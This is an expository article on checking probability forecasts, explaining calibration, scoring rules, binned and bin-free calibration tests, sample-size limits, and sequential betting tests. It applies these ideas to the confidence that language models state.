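# Calibration tests, the merging of opinions, and checking the probabilities that AI systems state

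## What it means to check a stated probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or program assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome. Meteorologists broadcast such numbers every evening, courts and hospitals use programs that produce them, and a language model (an AI system that generates text) will give one for almost any question a user types. Checking a forecast means comparing the number with what happened. Meteorologists call this forecast verification, and statisticians, economists and computer scientists have added a lot of theory to it, largely because a single outcome can't usually show whether the stated probability was right.

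### One report and one outcome

A single outcome can contradict a stated probability only if that probability is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a system states a probability of 70 per cent for an event. Whether or not the event happens, the outcome is consistent with that figure, and it would also be consistent with 20 or 99 per cent.

Foster and Vohra (2011) argue in *Calibration*, a survey of the theory, that a cleverer test could not do better with only one event. A reasonable test must rarely fail a forecaster whose probabilities are correct, say at most 5 per cent of the time. If the forecaster states 70 per cent and is correct, the event has a 30 per cent chance of not happening, so a test that rejected the report after either outcome would fail a correct forecaster at least 30 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the test must pass anyone who states a probability between 5 and 95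 per cent, whether or not the event happens.

Many forecasts that people care about are one-off. In 2011 President Obama said that the evidence that Osama bin Laden was in the compound American troops had raided amounted to "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks whether this outcome justified the number in any sense. It is hard to see how it could have, because finding bin Laden there would not have ruled out 20/80 either.

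So a check needs a sequence of events, handled in a fixed order. At each step the system has the record of the past (earlier outcomes, its own earlier reports, and whatever background information it receives) and states a probability *p* for the next event. Then the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, is added to the record. An earlier article by Dawid, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), describes a weather forecaster working this way, making each day's forecast in the light of everything up to that day rather than issuing a year's forecasts on 31 December. The events can be of different kinds, so one sequence can include rain in Denver, an election and a software failure. The checker uses only the pairs of report and outcome, not how the system arrived at its number. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*,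 adopt this restriction from Dawid under the name "prequential principle".

### Calibration, sharpness and scores on ten forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other value it uses. The table shows three imaginary systems that forecast the same ten events.

| Event | Outcome | Sorting system | Base-rate system | Overconfident system |
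|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The sorting system assigns a probability of 0.8 to five events, four of which happen, and 0.2 to five others, one of which happens. The base-rate system assigns 0.5 to all ten events, five of which happen. Both systems are calibrated, but the base-rate system gives the same number to the events that happen and to those that do not, so nobody could use it to decide on which day to carry an umbrella. Its number depends on the base rate, so where it rains on one day in ten, a base-rate forecaster gives 10 per cent every day. Dawid used a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency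 of rain to make the same point in 1982, that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, though many had treated it as a minimum requirement.

The base-rate system lacks sharpness, which is how far the reports are from the base rate. One can measure it as the average of (*p* − base rate)². Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only. They advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Maximising sharpness alone would favour the overconfident system, which is the sharpest of the three.

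A score summarizes the whole record in one number. The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both in this form. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) groups events with the same stated probability into bins and splits the Brier score into the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's stated probability and the frequency of the event in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins, which is low when most events in each bin turned out the same way.

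| System | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.090 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.240 |

The sorting and overconfident systems have the same refinement score because they sort the events identically; the overconfident one merely puts bad labels on good bins. Anyone who noticed this afterwards could replace 0.99 by 0.8 and 0.01 by 0.2 and repair it completely. No relabelling would help the base-rate system, which has only one bin. (Readers who go to the older literature should know that "sharpness" there can mean the refinement term, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) records.)

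The overconfident system does better than the base rate on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to what happened in events 5 and 8. The penalty for each is 0.98 on the Brier score, whose maximum is 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. We cannot tell from ten forecasts which ranking is "right", because that depends on how much a confident mistake harms the user.

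Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that believes *p* and states *s* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*². This equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)², which is smallest only when *s* = *p*. If the forecaster believes 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the number of misclassifications as a proper but not strictly proper score, because it depends only on which side of one half the stated probability falls.

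But a score has no natural pass mark. If the events are flips of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.25 in the long run, so 0.25 is excellent. The best attainable logarithmic score is the entropy of the process, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Foster and Vohra point out that a tester would have to know this entropy in advance. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but of little use for deciding whether one forecaster's probabilities are true.

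### Correct for this case, calibrated as a group, faithful to the inside

A record like the one above is evidence about whether the reports are calibrated as a group. It doesn't establish that the number reported in a particular case was correct, or that it matches the probability the system holds internally, though people often infer both.

In the table, one calibrated system gives event 1 a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5, so calibration alone does not determine the event's probability. Dawid illustrates the problem with Karl, who is about to sit a statistics examination. The rate at which Karl fails his other examinations gives one figure for his risk, the rate at which other students fail statistics gives another, and both are defensible. Narrowing the group to people more and more like Karl eventually leaves only Karl, who either fails or passes. Philosophers call this the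 reference class problem. Dawid says nobody should judge his forecasts by how close they are to objective individual risks, since "there are no such things!" He allows that a probability can be right relative to a stated body of information, and that more information will usually change it.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. Suppose that each person's outcome is already certain, 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, but that no feasible computation can tell the halves apart. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone is then wrong about each person, in the sense that 0.5 is far from the underlying 0 or 1, but no observer with limited computing power could detect the error. The paper notes that outcomes alone cannot even show whether the underlying probabilities are all 0 and 1 or lie somewhere in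 between.

For a person, whether a stated probability matches what they believe is a question of honesty. The question is less clear for a language model, because there are several places to look for a probability and they give different numbers.

A researcher can ask a language model to state a probability, which is called verbalized confidence, or can read the model's token probabilities. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a model writes, and at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore ask how a coin will land and look up the probability of "heads". Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, warn against treating that figure as the chance of heads, because the probability of a sentence is different from the probability of the event it describes. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a model that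 has learned to guess right as often as possible should put all its probability on "heads", since always naming the likelier side wins most often. A model that imitates written text will reproduce whatever bias the text has, and models commonly lean towards heads. Only an estimate of the event itself comes out at 60 per cent. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state that estimate outright.

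Some methods combine the two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin writing its confidence as "0." and then reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its interval, so 7 counts as 0.75. If 7 has probability 0.6 and 9 has probability 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83.

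Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer comes up. It needs no access to the model's internal numbers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that it takes about ten times the computation or more. With only four samples, the result can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. The method also measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

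Finally, researchers can fit a probe, a small statistical model that uses a language model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to predict whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated probabilities of one forecasting model over 3,020 runs. The two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But the expected calibration error, the average gap between probability and frequency across bins, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities, though binned errors of this kind are themselves biased. Stated probabilities above 0.5 were too high. This looks rather like the sorting and overconfident systems in the table, which sort cases similarly but differ in calibration. It is less clear whether the result shows that the model "knew" the better number, because researchers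 fit a probe to cases whose answers they already have, and some of its calibration may come from the fitting.

The claim that "the model is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which number it refers to. Published comparisons disagree about which number is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the best one can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

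### What a test can get wrong

The checker decides in advance which records will lead to rejection. Suppose a system says 70 per cent on ten occasions, and the rule is to reject it if four or fewer of the ten events happen. If 70 per cent is correct each time, the probability of four or fewer events is 4.7 per cent. This is the test's type I error, the chance of rejecting a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. So if the system is rejected, either its stated probabilities were wrong or something fairly improbable happened.

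Power is the chance of rejecting a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong, and it can be calculated only once we specify how they are wrong. If each event really has a 30 per cent chance, this rule rejects with probability 85 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, it rejects with probability 38 per cent, so the faulty system passes more often than not. If the chance is 90 per cent, the rule almost never rejects, because it tests only for stated probabilities that are too high.

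### Whole futures, and two lines of theory

Most theorems in this field are about a probability distribution over infinite sequences of outcomes. Any complete forecasting rule determines such a distribution. One of Dawid's examples is the rule that, after *n* days of which *r* were rainy, gives (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability of rain tomorrow. This rule gives 1/2 for the first day, 2/3 after one rainy day and 3/4 after two, so the probability of the run rain, rain, dry is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The same multiplication gives every finite run a probability, and these probabilities determine the probabilities of events that no finite record can settle, such as "it rains on infinitely many days".

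Conditional probability recovers the daily forecast from the distribution. The forecast for rain tomorrow is the total probability of the sequences that match the past and have rain tomorrow, divided by the total probability of all sequences that match the past. In symbols, P(rain tomorrow | past) = P(past, then rain) / P(past). Two forecasters with different distributions can therefore see the same past and state different probabilities without either making a reasoning error.

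One line of theory covers tests of stated probabilities against outcomes, including which rules will pass a forecaster who has the correct distribution and which will catch one who doesn't. The other involves no tester. It concerns the conditions under which two forecasters who see the same data must come to agree in their conditional probabilities, a convergence known as merging. According to Foster and Vohra, the two differ in direction. Calibration means that, at some distant date, a forecaster who looks back will find the forecasts consistent with past outcomes, while merging means the same for one who looks forward.

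## How a calibration test works on a fixed sample

Suppose a checker has a finished record of 200 forecasts and their outcomes. In the ten-forecast example, each system used only one or two values, so the checker could count how often the events at each value happened. But a system that states 0.71 one day and 0.73 the next may never use the same number twice. The checker then has to group forecasts that are close but not equal, and this grouping causes many of the difficulties of calibration testing.

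### The binned test, step by step

The checker divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and sorts the forecasts into them, then finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The table shows an imaginary record with 20 forecasts in each of ten bins. To keep the arithmetic simple, every forecast equals the midpoint of its bin.

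| Stated probability | Events expected | Events observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 11 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 13 | 12 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 13 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 17 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 18 | 0.05 |

The gaps average 0.07, or seven percentage points, which is about what a perfectly calibrated system would show by chance. If *n* events each have probability *p*, the observed frequency varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the average gap is about 0.8 times that. For 20 forecasts of 0.45 the average chance gap is 0.09, and for 20 forecasts of 0.05 it is 0.04. The average over all ten bins is 0.07. Because the ECE uses absolute values, a chance excess in one bin cannot cancel a chance shortfall in another.

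This bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A calibrated system with 2,000 forecasts in ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.022, and one with 20,000 about 0.007. The bias also grows with the number of bins, so the same 200 forecasts would give about 0.05 in five bins and 0.10 in twenty. Readers therefore need to know the number of forecasts and bins to interpret a published ECE, and a comparison of two systems on samples of different sizes favours the one with more data.

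The last step is to estimate how large the ECE could be by chance if the system were calibrated. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) recommends a simulation called consistency resampling. The checker treats the stated probabilities as correct and draws an artificial outcome for each forecast, so that a forecast of 0.7 gets a 1 with probability 0.7. The checker computes the ECE of this artificial record, repeats the simulation a few thousand times, and rejects the claim that the system is calibrated if its real ECE is larger than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. For the record in the table, the limit is about 0.10, so an ECE of 0.07 is not large enough to reject that claim.

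One can also subtract the part of the error that is due to chance, which is easiest with squared gaps. If a bin holds *n* forecasts, one subtracts from its squared gap the sum of (*y* − *p*)² over the bin, divided by *n*². A calibrated system then scores zero on average, though the score on a particular record can be negative. Lee and colleagues show that omitting this correction can reverse a comparison between systems. They construct an underconfident system, whose events are more predictable than its probabilities suggest. More predictable events produce less chance variation, and with their choice of bins the uncorrected error is lower on average for this system than for a perfectly calibrated one.

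Lee and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers show the effect of relying on raw ECE. The forecast here is the probability that the classifier's first choice is right. On 8,000 test images, after the same kind of recalibration, one classifier had an ECE of 0.62 per cent and failed their proposed test, while another had an ECE of 1.13 per cent and passed. Passing means only that the test found no significant miscalibration.

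### Two older test statistics

The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, from 1980, uses the same bins as the ECE but takes account of how much chance variation each bin should have. If *O* is the number of events observed in a bin of *n* forecasts with mean *p*, and *E* = *np* is the number expected, the statistic is

H = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / (*np*(1 − *p*)),

summed over the bins. For the table it is 7.5. If the probabilities are correct and came from outside the sample, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which exceeds 18.3 only 5 per cent of the time. (If an analyst fitted the forecasting model to these same outcomes, the usual convention is eight degrees of freedom, with a limit of 15.5.) The approximation is poor in the outermost bins, where the table expects a single event or a single non-event, and simulation is safer there.

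Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, needs no bins. It compares the Brier score with the value to expect if the stated probabilities are correct, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The test divides the difference between the actual and expected totals by its standard deviation:

Z = Σ (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √(Σ (1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)).

In the table, the Brier score is 0.1815, compared with an expected 0.1675, and Z is 1.07. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects calibration only if Z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, so it does not reject it here.

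Spiegelhalter's test can miss serious errors because the factor (1 − 2*p*) is positive when *p* is below one half and negative when it is above. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.3 to half its events and 0.7 to the rest, and both numbers are ten percentage points too high. The two errors then cancel, and Z is zero on average however much data the checker collects. The test is good at detecting overconfidence and underconfidence, where the errors have opposite signs on the two sides of one half. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test would detect the uniform error, but it needs more data to detect any particular pattern because its power is spread over many.

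### How many forecasts a test needs

Sample size is easiest to work out for a single stated value. Suppose a system says 0.9 and the checker suspects that the events happen less often. The checker wants a one-sided test with a type I error of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. If *p*₀ is the stated probability and *p*₁ the true one, the required number of cases is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

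The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false rejections, and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. If the true probability is 0.8, the test needs about 69 cases, and the checker rejects if fewer than about 84 per cent of the events happen. If the true probability is 0.85, the test needs about 250 cases, and if it is 0.88, about 1,470. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes roughly twenty times as many cases.

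These counts include only forecasts at 0.9, so a system that gives 0.9 in one forecast out of ten would need about 690 forecasts in all for the easiest of the three comparisons. With only 20 forecasts at 0.9, the checker can reject calibration when 15 or fewer of the events happen. This rule would wrongly reject a calibrated system 4.3 per cent of the time. If the true probability is 0.8, the rule detects the error only 37 per cent of the time. Passing a ten-bin check on 200 forecasts is therefore weak evidence of calibration in any particular bin.

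If the checker tests ten independent bins separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false rejection, a correct system has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one test. The checker can divide the 5 per cent among the bins, though this lowers the power of each test. The same problem and correction apply to tests on many subgroups of cases. The sample size must also be fixed in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look bad makes a false rejection more likely. For stated probabilities near 0 or 1, the result depends mostly on how many of the rare outcomes the sample contains, and it may contain none.

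### Questions that share a cause

All of this arithmetic treats the forecasts' errors as independent, but often they are not. If one party does unexpectedly well in an election, twenty forecasts about that election made on the same morning will tend to be wrong together.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. If each cluster contains *m* questions and the errors *y* − *p* within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With 20 questions in each of ten clusters and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 200 outcomes are about as informative as 42 independent ones. A checker who ignored the clustering and ran a one-sided 5 per cent test on the average error would reject a correct system about 23 per cent of the time.

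Asking more questions about the same ten elections helps little. At a correlation of 0.2, each election's questions count as at most 1/0.2 = 5 independent outcomes, so all ten elections count as at most 50, even with thousands of questions in each. Running a model twenty times on one question is the extreme case, because all twenty runs share a single outcome. If the model states the same probability each time, the runs count as one forecast.

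The effect on the ECE depends on where the clustered forecasts fall. If two questions from each cluster fall in each bin, the variance within a bin rises by a factor of only 1.2, although the errors in different bins become correlated. If each cluster fills a bin by itself, the ECE that a calibrated system shows by chance rises from 0.07 to about 0.15.

A checker can allow for clusters by adding up the errors within each one and treating the ten sums as the data, or by resampling whole clusters rather than single forecasts. Either way the real sample size is ten, and a variance estimated from ten numbers is rough. Clustering matters when the system answers many related questions before any of them has been settled. If it instead sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast, and its probabilities are correct given the outcomes so far, its errors are uncorrelated even when the events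 are strongly dependent.

### What bins hide

Chance makes the ECE too large, but binning can also make it too small. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 might hold equal numbers of forecasts at 0.62 and 0.78. If the events forecast at 0.62 happen 78 per cent of the time and those forecast at 0.78 happen 62 per cent of the time, the average forecast and the frequency of events in the bin are both 0.70. The gap in the bin is then zero, although every forecast in it is off by 16 percentage points. More data would not reveal this error unless the bins were also made narrower.

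So the checker has to trade one error against the other. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated records with a known true calibration error and found that the number of bins with the lowest bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the bias and found the number of bins that minimizes those limits. The common practice of using fifteen bins for every model and dataset has no such justification.

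The choice of bins also affects the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated system's points lie near the diagonal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* replaces fixed bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The algorithm merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher stated probability has the lower observed frequency. Suppose a system makes ten forecasts at each of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the events happen with frequencies of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle two frequencies are out of order, so the algorithm pools those groups into one group of twenty with a frequency of 0.4. The curve's values at the four stated probabilities are then 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9.

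Because the data determine the bins, two analysts with the same record will draw the same diagram. The curve also provides a measure of miscalibration, which is how much the Brier score would improve if the curve's values replaced the stated probabilities. In this example, it is 0.025. Since the curve is fitted to the same outcomes, even a calibrated system shows some improvement, so the diagram needs bands. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* distinguishes consistency bands, which show where the curve would probably lie if the system were calibrated, from confidence bands, which show the range of true frequencies that the data allow.

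Isotonic regression also has a drawback, because it treats every fall in the curve as noise. Events forecast at 0.4 might really happen more often than events forecast at 0.6. Ten cases of each are too few to tell, but even if ten thousand of each showed this reversal, the fitted curve would still be flat between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why no test detects every miscalibration

When forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, no method, even one without bins, will find every calibration error given enough data.

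A system could state probabilities to twelve decimal places, spread evenly between 0 and 1, for events that happen exactly when the last six digits, read as a fraction, are smaller than the stated probability. For example, 0.700000250000 ends in 0.25, which is smaller than 0.7, so the event happens. About 70 per cent of the events forecast at about 0.7 then happen, and the same holds at every other level. But the exact number stated determines each outcome, so the true ECE is one third. In a sample of a few thousand forecasts, almost none agree in the first six decimals. Unless a checker looks for this particular rule, the record looks like one from a calibrated system, and there are endlessly many other rules like it.

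Lee and colleagues prove a general version. They assume only that the miscalibration curve, which is the true frequency minus the stated probability at each stated value, is continuous. The curve can therefore rise and fall arbitrarily fast but has no jumps. For any test that rejects calibrated systems at most 5 per cent of the time, and for every sample size, there are systems with a calibration error of 0.1 that the test misses about 95 per cent of the time or more. This is no better than rejecting systems at random 5 per cent of the time.

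Estimating the calibration error is no easier than testing for it. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), if a system's forecasts can take every value in some interval around one half, then for any estimate of the squared calibration error there is some process under which the estimate's average is off by at least 0.125. This bound is the same however many forecasts there are.

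Progress requires assuming that the miscalibration curve is fairly smooth. Lee and colleagues measure smoothness by a number *s*. With *s* = 1, the curve can change at most in proportion to the change in the stated probability, and lower values allow rougher curves. For yes-or-no events, the smallest calibration error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −2*s*/(4*s* + 1). With *s* = 1 this is *n* to the power −0.4, so detecting an error half as large takes about 5.7 times as many forecasts. With *s* = 0.5 it takes 8 times as many, and for very smooth curves the figure approaches the familiar 4. Their test, T-Cal, attains this rate by using more bins as the sample grows. Because *s* is unknown in practice, a second version runs the test with 2, 4, 8, 16 and more bins, divides the permitted 5 per cent false-alarm rate among these tests, and rejects calibration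 if any one of them does. This increases the smallest detectable error by only a logarithmic factor.

T-Cal's false-rejection guarantee does not depend on the smoothness assumption. A checker can therefore rely on a rejection in the usual way, but a pass is informative only to someone who accepts that assumption.

Chatterjee and Barber estimate the squared calibration error without bins. They sort the forecasts by stated probability, multiply each error *y* − *p* by the error of its neighbour, and average the products. If the probabilities are right, neighbouring errors have no common tendency, so the products average zero. If the forecasts in some region are too high, neighbouring errors there both tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *V* is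 the total up-and-down movement of the miscalibration curve. *V* is small for most ordinary models but very large for the system with the secret decimals.

Their test also controls false rejections at any sample size, but it is conservative. With 200 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a limit of about 0.062, or a typical error of 25 percentage points. Chatterjee and Barber give a second test for large samples.

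These difficulties do not arise for a system that uses few values. If it states only multiples of 5 per cent, there are 21 possible forecasts, and with enough data the checker can test each one as in the calculation for 0.9.

### Distance from calibration

The system with the secret decimals has an ECE of one third, yet rounding its forecasts to six places would make it almost perfectly calibrated, so it may not deserve such a high ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example. There are two equally common kinds of case. The event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. A system that always forecasts 0.5 is calibrated. If it instead forecasts 0.499 for the first kind and 0.501 for the second, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although its forecasts have hardly changed and are, if anything, slightly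 better. Ten equal bins also give 0.499, because the boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts. With eleven bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error is zero.

They propose instead to measure a system's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in its stated probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001. It changes smoothly with the forecasts and does not depend on bins.

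But a record of stated probabilities and outcomes does not determine this distance, because the nearest calibrated system may assign different probabilities to two cases that received the same forecast. Błasiok and colleagues show that the same record can be compatible with a distance of order 0.1 and with one of order 0.01, and that the gap is never worse than quadratic, as it is here. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) studies how hard it is to determine the distance when the checker can see the cases themselves.

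The record alone still gives useful limits on the distance. Sampling error aside, the binned ECE plus the bin width is an upper limit. The record in the table has an ECE of 0.07 and bins 0.1 wide, so its upper limit is 0.17. A lower limit comes from the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average obtainable by multiplying each error *y* − *p* by a weight between −1 and 1. The weights may change no faster than the stated probability, so forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 must receive nearly the same weight and their opposite errors cancel.

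This measure also makes a practical test possible. In *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) define a test that should accept a perfectly calibrated system and reject one whose distance, in the most favourable reading of the record, is at least ε. It must be right at least two thirds of the time, and a majority vote over several independent samples makes it more reliable. With *n* forecasts, no test can do this for ε much below 1/√*n*. Hu and colleagues reach that limit by rewriting the search for the best weights as a problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. The computing time then grows only slightly faster than *n*, whereas general methods need time that grows at least as fast as *n*². They also prove that tests based on several binned and smoothed versions of the ECE need on the order of ε^−2.5 forecasts rather than ε^−2.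 For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 forecasts instead of 10,000.

### Measures that are useful for decisions

A small distance from calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are safe to act on. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* with a system much like the last example. Suppose storms come on 75 per cent of days and an airline cancels flights when the stated probability is at least 0.75. If the system gives 0.749 before every storm and 0.751 before every calm day, its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. Yet the airline makes the wrong decision every day, because it flies in storms and cancels in calm weather.

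The ECE of this system is about 0.376, which is high enough to justify caution. In general, the ECE is an upper limit on how much a user who acts when a forecast exceeds some threshold could gain by relabelling the forecasts. But nobody can estimate it without assumptions. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if one can estimate its value from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions.

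As a compromise, Rossellini and colleagues take every interval of stated probabilities, add up the errors *y* − *p* of the forecasts inside it, and divide by the size of the whole sample. The largest absolute result is the Cutoff Calibration Error. In the table, the worst interval has four more events than expected, so the figure is 4/200 = 0.02. Whatever their threshold, a user could have gained at most twice this figure on that record by relabelling the forecasts, provided that the relabelling kept them in order. The researchers defend this restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 per cent. The margin of error they prove is wide, at about 22.4/√*n* for *n* forecasts at 95 per cent confidence, and falls to 0.05 only with about 200,000 forecasts.

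*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seeks a guarantee against every relabelling, including those that change the order. It first shows that this is impossible if users act on the exact number stated. Suppose a calibrated system spreads its forecasts evenly between one third and two thirds. In a finite record of any length, all the forecasts are different, so with hindsight one could relabel each forecast with its own outcome and reduce the average squared error by at least 1/9. The record of a calibrated system would therefore always look as if its user had missed a large gain.

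In their solution, the user rounds the stated probability to a grid before acting, and the guarantee covers decisions based on the rounded number. Binned ECE already works this way, with a sampling error that shrinks like *n* to the power −1/3. The new measure chooses the fineness of the grid by balancing rounding error against calibration error. Its sampling error shrinks like *n* to the power −1/2 times a logarithm, and no measure with the same guarantee can do much better. If one sets all the unknown constants to one, this error is smaller than binned ECE's only when the record has more than twenty million forecasts, so one can infer little about ordinary samples from the rates alone. Bairaktari and colleagues found in their experiments, though, that the new measure varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

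## Testing by betting against the forecaster

Fixed-sample tests assume that the checker chooses the number of forecasts in advance and looks at the result once. People who monitor a forecasting system rarely do this. They check the results every day and are most likely to stop and report when the results look bad, a practice statisticians call optional stopping.

Suppose a checker computes Spiegelhalter's Z every evening and rejects the system the first time Z falls outside the range that the 5 per cent test allows. If the checker computes Z after each of five equal batches of forecasts, the chance of rejecting a correct system is about 14 per cent. With a hundred batches, it is about 37 per cent. A checker who never stops is certain to reject a correct system eventually, because Z becomes nearly independent of its earlier values as forecasts accumulate. For example, Z after 10,000 forecasts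 has a correlation of only about 0.1 with Z after 100, so it has nearly a fresh 5 per cent chance of falling outside the range, and there is no limit to the number of such chances.

Even a few chances to stop early can make a test reject wrongly too often. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a t-test at the 5 per cent level on 600 forecasts. When the checker could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the test wrongly rejected 12 per cent of the time, and up to 15 per cent in some settings.

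### The sceptic's account

The alternative is to let a sceptic bet play money against the forecaster. A forecaster who says 0.7 should be willing to sell, for 0.70, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The sceptic starts with one unit, thinks the right probability is 0.5, and therefore spends half the money on each kind of ticket. The sceptic then has 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 units if the event happens and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 units if it doesn't, and stakes the whole sum on the next forecast.

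In general, a sceptic who bets as if the probability were *b*, when the forecaster says *p*, multiplies the capital by *b*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*) if it does not. If *p* is correct, the expected multiplier is

*p* × *b*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *b*) = 1,

whatever *b* is. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, so the capital of someone betting against a correct forecaster is a martingale that never goes below zero.

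Ville's inequality, from a 1939 doctoral thesis, implies that the chance of such capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting once the capital reaches 20, and let *q* be the probability that this happens within the first thousand rounds. Every bet was fair, so the expected capital after a thousand rounds is still 1. The runs that reached 20 contribute at least 20*q* to that expectation and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so 20*q* is at most 1. The same argument works for any number of rounds. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the gambler's version, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

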